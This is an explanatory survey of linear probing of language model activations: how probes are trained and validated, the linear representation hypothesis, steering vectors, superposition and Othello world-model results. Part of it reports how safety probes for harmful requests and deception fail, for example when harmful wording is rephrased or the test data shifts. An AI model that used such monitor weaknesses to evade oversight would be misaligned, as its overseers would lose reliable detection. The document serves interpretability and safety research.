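# Whether language models represent task capabilities and safety behaviours linearly, and whether probes can read them out

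## What a probe reads from a language model

Language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Between the words that go in and the prediction that comes out, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every word. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the products, which gives a score for some concept, such as whether a statement is true. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, counts true statements, deceptive responses and coming refusals among the things that probes have picked up, and notes that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to train one. Results like these lend support to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in the space of those numbers. (It has several versions,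 some much stronger than others.)

The hypothesis could be useful for AI safety. If a capability such as solving arithmetic problems and a safety behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests each have a direction in a model's activations, developers could monitor both through those activations and measure how much the two directions overlap. How much of this is possible depends on what a probe's score shows.

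### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. All vectors in a given model have the same length: 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama model. In each layer an attention step collects information from the current and earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token by itself. Neither step replaces the token's vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

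$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 adds to it is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

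An activation is the stream's vector for one token after one layer. The choice of token matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can carry information about the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore probe the last token, and Tsatsos averages over the last eight.

The choice of layer also matters. The paper that introduced the method, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), studied image classifiers and pointed out that a layer cannot add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, but can make existing information easier to use. It compares a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of data. The dump contains more information, but a person in danger could use only the picture. In ResNet-50, an image network, a probe on the first block misclassified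 94% of test images, while a probe on the last block misclassified 31%. A linear probe measures how accessible information is, so its failure does not prove that the information is missing. A more complex classifier may still find it.

### Training a probe

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, follow what is now the standard recipe. They wanted to detect sycophancy, which in their study means giving in to a user who pushes back. They generated 3,000 conversations in which the user insists on a false claim and 3,000 in which the user insists on an opinion. Two models, Gemma-3-12B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the replies, and GPT-5 labelled each conversation as sycophantic or not. (A human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of the labels.) For each kind of conversation they kept 500 examples per label, matched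 for length, and recorded the activation at the token that closes the reply, at every layer. On each layer's activations they then fitted a logistic regression, which turns an activation $x$ into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The language model stays fixed.

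A probe has to be tested on texts that were not used to fit it. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights and a constant can separate almost any set of 4,097 points, however they are labelled, so a perfect score on a thousand training conversations would be no evidence that the probe works. On new conversations of the same kind, the probes of Baez and colleagues reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

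### Six activations on a plane

A simpler way to find a direction, which requires no fitting, is to average the activations on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. An activation's score is its dot product with this difference of means.

In a made-up example, there are six activations of two numbers each. The three with the concept have a mean of (3, 2) and the three without it have a mean of (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 1). The activation (3, 2) then scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

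| Activation | Concept | Score along (2, 1) | Score of a probe with w = (2, −1), b = −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | present | 8 | 1.5 |
| (4, 3) | present | 11 | 2.5 |
| (2, 1) | present | 5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | absent | 2 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | absent | 1 | −3.5 |
| (2, 2) | absent | 6 | −0.5 |

Pairing each activation that has the concept with each one that lacks it gives nine pairs. The difference of means orders eight of them correctly and gets (2, 1) against (2, 2) wrong, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Logistic regression can choose any direction, and the last column gives one that it could reach. Every activation with the concept scores above zero and every other one below, so the AUROC is 1. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, although both read the same concept from the same six points.

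The two directions also have different effects when added to an activation. Adding the difference of means to the average without the concept, (1, 1), gives the average with it, (3, 2). Adding the probe's direction, (2, −1), instead gives (3, 0), where none of the examples lie. This suggests why the best probe can be a poor tool for changing a model's behaviour.

Steering applies this addition to a running model. The experimenter replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, then runs the remaining layers. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, divide such work into representation reading and representation control. Baez and colleagues did both. On the Llama model, their difference-of-means vector for opinions changed the rate of sycophantic replies by 59%,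 and the one for facts changed it by 22%.

### Random labels and selectivity

A probe is itself a learner. Given enough examples it may pick up the task on its own, from raw material that any decent encoding of the text would supply. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to put a number on this. They probed ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers, for parts of speech. Then they built a control task: each word in the vocabulary received a random tag out of the same 45, and kept that tag wherever it occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it this arbitrary list, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

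$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on real parts of speech, but the second could have learned nearly any labelling of words, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. This is much of the reason for keeping probes linear, though a linear probe that scores 71.2% on random tags is still memorising a lot. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect this is because the identity of the word is easier to recover from the first layer.

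The control works because each word is given a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels on inputs. If each example got a new random label, no pattern would carry over to new text, and even a very powerful probe would score at chance on held-out examples. The need to tie labels to words limits the method. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) observes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. Truth, deception and harmfulness are all properties of whole sentences.

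*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they can distinguish successes from failures at the same position.

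### Surface cues

Even a highly selective probe may detect a different property from the one intended. In a typical dataset, harmful requests use different words from harmless ones, and often a different style, so a probe for harm may only be detecting keywords through the model's activations. The easiest check is to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, an equally simple classifier trained on word counts without access to the model.

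Wang and colleagues ran this check on probes for malicious requests. The probes scored above 98% on held-out examples from their training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of these questions as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions of questions from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, accuracy on them rose to between 83% and 100%. Much of what the probes had learned was the phrasing typical of such collections.

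Testing a probe on held-out domains, meaning data from a source it never saw, exposes reliance on cues that a word-count baseline is too crude to express. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on HarmBench and to 15.2% on AdvBench. These two sets contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them depends entirely on the probe's threshold for calling a request harmful. A threshold can fail on a new dataset even when the probe still tends to score harmful requests above harmless ones. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one set caught only 19% to 34% of those in another, yet the probes still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 on the second set.

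Tsatsos also shows that the probes' advantage over text-only classifiers depends heavily on the test set. XSTest pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person, so alarming words occur in both safe and harmful questions. On this collection, the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by different authors, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) likewise finds that word-based classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks but much worse when the training and test data don't share distinctive keywords.

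Probes sometimes outperform baseline classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that read which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes identified the property that the wording was meant to disguise with 79.1% accuracy. One baseline used word sequences and the other used sentence embeddings, which capture some meaning as well as vocabulary. Both were about 62% accurate.

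### Information the model does not use

If a probe passes all of these checks, the activations encode the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but later layers may not use it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can read out information that a network does not need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Most of the information came from the networks' initial, pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, replacing these with random vectors lowered the score for the same type of network from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. An activation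 can therefore contain information because it was there at the start and nothing removed it. Language models are trained on text about almost every subject, so their activations probably contain a lot of information that they don't need for a given task.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removes from the activations the component that the probe reads, and repeats this with new probes. If the model needs the property, its predictions should get worse. High probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much worse they got. Belinkov also describes an earlier experiment in which adjusting activations along a probe's gradient improved a language model's grammar on sentences that tested subject–verb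 agreement, so some probes do find information the model uses, but accuracy alone doesn't show which ones.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) test whether a model uses the same features as a probe that reads truth from its activations. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a sum of many learned directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On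 statements that had not been used for the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features also affect the model's answers. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" 4 times, and the model became no more accurate. The intervention showed that the model uses the shared features, but it also pushed the model towards answering "False" regardless of whether the statement was true.

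## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for claims of very different strength. Some mean only that a linear probe can read certain concepts from a model's activations. Others mean that the model also uses the directions the probe finds, or that it represents everything linearly. Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily support the other two.

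### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found a regularity in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network: "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same result as "man" minus "woman". If that holds, a single vector $v$ leads from male words to female ones:

$$\mathrm{vec}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{vec}(\text{king}) + v.$$

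The early evidence was uneven, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The usual test is to complete "a is to b as c is to ..." with the word whose vector is closest in direction to $\mathrm{vec}(b) - \mathrm{vec}(a) + \mathrm{vec}(c)$. With GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, this gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one collection, but for less than 30% in BATS, a larger collection.

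The current name spread after Elhage, Hume and colleagues claimed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neural networks represent features (properties of the input, such as its language) as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found 5 papers on Google Scholar that had used the term by the end of 2022, and 447 from 2025 alone. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify using linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

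Elhage and colleagues' sentence does not specify how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. Smith's strong version allows a few exceptions, but Lee and colleagues shorten it to "all", so a single counterexample can refute it. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is such a counterexample.

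The strong version matters for safety because some interpretability researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. This requires every feature to be a direction and each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand. Smith doubts both. A model might encode coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity could then learn nine directions, one for each combination, which would describe the model less well than the original six. A direction might also represent something like a loop counter, which has no meaning outside the procedure that uses it.

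Smith's other argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that some knowledge is tacit. A chess player may well have an explicit mental picture of the board, but some mechanism still has to use that picture to choose a move. If the mechanism had to represent every rule it follows, it would also have to represent the rules for using those representations, and so on without end. At some point it must act in accordance with the way knights move without representing that rule. A list of directions could leave out such dispositions.

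### Subspace, measurement and intervention

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three other versions, which concern a single concept rather than the number of concepts. In the subspace version, all pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ along the same line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read how probable the concept is. In the intervention version, adding a vector to the model's representation changes the concept without changing others.

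They proved that, at a model's last layer and under certain assumptions, the three are connected. The proof starts from the softmax, the formula that turns the last activation $h$ into a probability for each token $y$ with stored vector $u_y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h \cdot u_{y'}}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

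$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe that needs no training, because its weights are the difference between two stored vectors. Any two tokens give such a probe, even if they are unrelated. The hypothesis adds that $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ and the differences for the other pairs point the same way, so one direction reads gender for all of them. A direction built from word pairs can isolate a concept better than a trained probe. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to recognise French could learn to rely on gender as well, while a direction built from word pairs would not.

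Adding a steering vector $s$ to $h$ changes the log-odds above by $s \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$. A good steering vector for gender therefore has a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The choice between English and French is not causally separable from the choice between English and Russian.

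The best vector for steering a concept is thus not, in general, the direction that reads it. To connect them, Park and colleagues replace the dot product with a different inner product, a rule that takes two vectors to a number and so defines lengths and angles. Their causal inner product makes causally separable concepts perpendicular:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top C^{-1} b,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how they vary across the vocabulary. Multiplying a concept's reading direction by $C^{-1}$ then gives its steering vector. The formula assumes that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any causally separable concept. Even with this assumption, a whole family of inner products qualifies. Park and colleagues use the simplest member and acknowledge that they have no principle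 for singling it out.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical changes and translations. For each word pair, the researchers computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with it. The left-out pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. Adding the gender steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

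These steering results are less surprising than they look, because the model only takes the dot product of the last activation with each token vector to produce its output. Adding a vector that changes one of these dot products therefore changes the output too. At a middle layer, a vector that changes a dot product with the activation may not change the output, because many more computations follow.

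The approach also needs pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. However, Lee and colleagues note that the theory still covers only the last layer.

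### A version that an experiment can refute

No experiment can refute the weak version, Lee and colleagues argue, because its defenders can always reply that a non-linear feature was not one of the "some". Confirming it for one feature also says little about another feature, or about next year's models. They propose that each claim should concern one feature $f$ in one model $M$, at one location $l$, on one distribution of inputs $D$. The feature is linearly decodable there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

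$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell_f\left(W h_M^{l}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $y_f(x)$ is the correct label, $\ell_f$ measures how wrong the reading is, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the researcher will tolerate. If $\ell_f$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate. It is a separate claim that the model causally uses the feature, and anyone who makes it has to specify the intervention that tests it.

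Linear decodability is defined for a particular set of inputs, so a feature that is linearly decodable on one dataset may not be on another. Even if it is decodable on both, the probes may need different weights, with no single direction that works for both. Linear decodability alone therefore doesn't guarantee what a developer would want from a monitor.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that produce the same probability distribution or in none of them. Separately trained models don't produce exactly the same distribution, so each new model still has to be tested.

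### Black or white, mine or yours

Results on OthelloGPT, a small transformer, show that whether a representation looks linear can depend on the choice of feature. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any row of the opponent's discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on lists of moves to predict the next legal move. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. They then probed the network's activations for the state of each square. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones, which suggested that the network encoded the board, but not linearly.

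*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, from worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
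| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%, so the linear probes for colour learned little beyond that. Colour is hard for a linear probe because it depends on the product of two numbers. The first is +1 if the disc is "mine" (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is "yours". The second is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when their product is +1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can recover either number but not their product, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

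By Lee and colleagues' definitions, "black" and "mine" are different features, and only "mine" is linearly decodable when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is strict. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.3, both would be linearly decodable in most layers.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the network uses these directions to choose moves. They took 1,000 positions and tried to flip the owner of one disc by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it, slightly fewer than the 0.12 that Li and colleagues achieved with more elaborate, gradient-based edits. When the intervention erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02.

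However, the network doesn't rely only on them to find legal moves. From around the middle of the game, it often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Interventions still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them, so the network probably uses both the board and some shortcut.

Later work supports the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

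A failed linear probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature, but a researcher who is free to redefine the feature can keep trying until some linear probe succeeds. Nanda and colleagues use gravity as an example. If a neuron's value were the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. "Mine" and "yours" are more than a convenient relabelling because they also predicted the effects of the interventions.

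### Why a model might use directions

The softmax gives a reason to expect linear structure at the last layer, because the model has to separate likely from unlikely tokens there using only dot products. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) argues that the softmax and the usual training loss together promote linear structure in the representations that predict the next token.

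Elhage and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect linear representations at every layer. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a non-linear function. If an earlier layer represents a feature as a direction, the neuron can pick it out in one step. A feature in any other format would take more steps to read.

A model also seems to have enough directions for the concepts it needs to represent. An activation of 4,096 numbers allows at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and language surely involves more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores many more features by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. These features interfere slightly, which is tolerable as long as only a few are active in any one text.

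How many features fit depends on how they are read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that the literature often merges. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of vectors $a_i$, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength $z_i$:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i.$$

Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is also a probe $b_i$ whose reading $b_i \cdot h$ is within some error $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$. That reading is

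$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

and the second term is interference from all the other features.

Suppose there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. Classical results show that if any decoding method is allowed, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover the features from an activation. A non-linear decoder can search for the combination of a few features that reproduces the whole activation. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough and that on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary. The $k^2$ arises because interference from $k$ features can add up, so keeping the total below $\varepsilon$ means each can contribute only about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has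 to grow with $k^2$ to make them that small.

With a million features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the formula for non-linear decoding by 8, the lower bound for linear probes by 40, and their upper bound by 100. Under either kind of decoding, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the activation, so superposition is possible in principle. The proofs show what an ideal arrangement could store, and a trained model may do worse. They also allow for features that a model represents as directions but that no linear probe can read accurately, because too many others are active at once.

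Garg and colleagues use "cat" and "happy" to show that a feature's representation vector and its probe can point in different directions. For example, suppose the representation vectors are $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (1, 1)$, and the probes are $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -1)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$. A text with both features has the activation (2, 1), and each probe reads 1. A text with only the happy feature has the activation (1, 1), and the cat probe reads 0. The probes work perfectly, but their cosine similarity is −0.71, which would suggest that the features are nearly opposites, while the cosine similarity of the representation vectors is 0.71, which would suggest that the features overlap heavily.

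Garg and colleagues constructed a large set of features whose representation vectors all point almost the same way. The probes also all point almost the same way, but each is nearly perpendicular to the vector of the feature it reads. Every probe is still accurate. Such arrangements require long vectors, however. If all vectors have lengths close to 1 and the probes are very accurate, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's vector, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

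### Middle layers, random concepts and rare facts

The proofs about the softmax apply to the last layer, but most of the evidence comes from other layers. Lee and colleagues list studies in which probing and steering worked best in the middle layers, for concepts such as sentiment and political perspective. One study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Nonlinear representations occurred most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues call this an open problem. The proofs are also about choices between next tokens, whereas refusal and truthfulness are properties of a whole reply. The proofs therefore give little support to the middle-layer results, although papers about those layers sometimes cite them.

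At every layer, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises its score along $v$ by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$, so steering along a probe's direction changes the probe's score. This doesn't establish whether the rest of the model responds.

Another objection is that the perpendicular pattern Park and colleagues reported for unrelated concepts appears practically everywhere, including in random data. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and the later, longer *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, both make this argument. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, as the causal inner product does, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. A value close to zero is therefore weak evidence that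 a model represents two concepts separately.

Park and colleagues also found that the directions for some related concepts, such as verb forms and pairs of languages, were not perpendicular. Some of this similarity also comes from how the directions are defined. The directions from French to German and from French to Spanish both start from French words, so they would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if all the word vectors were random. The alignment of left-out word pairs is better evidence, because random vectors would not produce it.

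Linearity may also depend on the training data. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map could take a model's activation for a country to its activation for the capital, but that no such map worked well from companies to their chief executives, although the model had learned both kinds of fact. Such a map is a whole matrix plus a constant, so this is a broader kind of linearity than a single direction. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, then showed in GPT-J and OLMo 7B that these maps tend to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, and to fail for rarer ones. It is still unknown whether frequency causes linearity. If it does, tests on common, textbook concepts will make models look more linear than they are.

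### Comparing two directions

A probe's weights and a difference of means are both lists of 4,096 numbers, so software will happily compute their cosine similarity. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they are different mathematical objects. A difference of means is a displacement: it leads from one activation to another. A probe is a function that turns an activation into a number. The difference shows when we describe the same activations in new coordinates by multiplying each one by an invertible matrix $A$. Displacements change in the same way as activations, but a probe has to change in the opposite way to keep its readings the same:

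$$h \to Ah, \qquad v \to Av, \qquad w \to A^{-\top}w, \qquad \text{since } (A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah) = w \cdot h.$$

The cat and happy example comes from exactly such a change. Start with coordinates in which the two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their probes have the same weights. Then apply

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The feature vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the probes become (1, −1) and (0, 1). The probes give the same readings as before, but the cosine similarity of the feature vectors has gone from 0 to 0.71, and that of the probes from 0 to −0.71.

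To compare a probe with a displacement, a researcher has to choose an inner product, and the result depends on the choice. Some properties don't require one, such as whether a direction lies in a given subspace, which is the same under any invertible change of coordinates. Cosine similarity stays the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and measuring the strength of a steering vector also requires a fixed scale. Yao and colleagues see the dispute over Park and colleagues' claim that concepts are perpendicular as a question of which inner product supports the claim, and why.

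The architecture sometimes rules out an inner product. In standard attention, a model compares tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the model's output unchanged but can change the angles between keys. Those angles therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model uses. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosine similarities there.

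Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that its geometry is real even if other weights might have done the same job. But they say that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the geometry recurs across training runs.

The same caution applies to directions from different layers. Activations at layer 10 and layer 20 have the same number of dimensions, so researchers often carry a direction from one to the other unchanged. Yao and colleagues point out that the two layers may still use different coordinate systems, so comparing them requires an explicit map. Leaving the direction unchanged is one such map, and it is a reasonable first guess because each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream. It seems to work fairly well in OthelloGPT, where Nanda and colleagues found that their probes pointed in similar directions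 across layers. Researchers would need to check this in a large language model before treating a low cosine similarity between layers as a sign that a concept has changed.

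## Task skills and the requirements of a request

"The model represents arithmetic" can mean four things. Suppose a user asks for 17 times 24. The model's activations may show that the request calls for a calculation rather than a translation (recognition). They may contain a vector that makes the model calculate when added to its activations on another prompt (triggering). They may indicate, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will be right (predicted success). The 
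statement can also refer to the skill itself, the procedure in the model's weights that computes 408 from 17 and 24.

A probe learns from differences between activations on different inputs. To train a probe for task recognition, researchers can compare requests for arithmetic with requests for translation. To train one that predicts success, they can compare questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong. A vector that triggers a task also comes from activations, although only an intervention can show that it works. The skill itself is in the weights, which are the same whether the prompt is about multiplication or poetry, so a probe has no examples of the model without the skill to learn from. An activation may contain an intermediate result, such as 340 for 17 times 20, but this only reflects the use of the skill on one input. To study the skill in general, researchers have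 to alter the weights, compare models or test a model on many problems.

Such tests are also hard to interpret. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may fail a reasoning task because of memory or attention, or succeed on a task but do worse once the rules change. They sort capabilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills based on human psychology, not the internals of models. A direction trained on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore have little to do with reasoning in particular.

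### What a request requires

*Structured but Silent* is the fullest test of recognition, and labels each request by its source, transformation and world effect. The source is "available" if the request or the model's own stable knowledge contains what is needed, and "external" if someone has to look it up. The transformation is "retrieve-only" or "transform", which covers calculating, comparing and ranking. The world effect is "observe" or "mutate", which covers changes such as booking or deleting something. A request to name the element with the symbol Fe is labelled available, retrieve-only and observe. A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one first is labelled external, transform and mutate.

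The researchers trained their probes on 1,600 requests, 200 for each of the eight combinations. Half came from existing benchmarks, supplemented with generated requests. GPT-5-mini wrote the other half in groups of eight, with one request for each combination and a shared scenario, so that the topic would not predict the label. For each of the three properties, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the last prompt token, and they chose the layer using separate requests. The 920 test requests included 400 from five domains excluded from the generated training data and 200 from other benchmarks.

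The table gives the percentage of requests with all three labels correct. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| | Probes, main test | Model's own answer, main test | Probes, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.3 | 58.2 |

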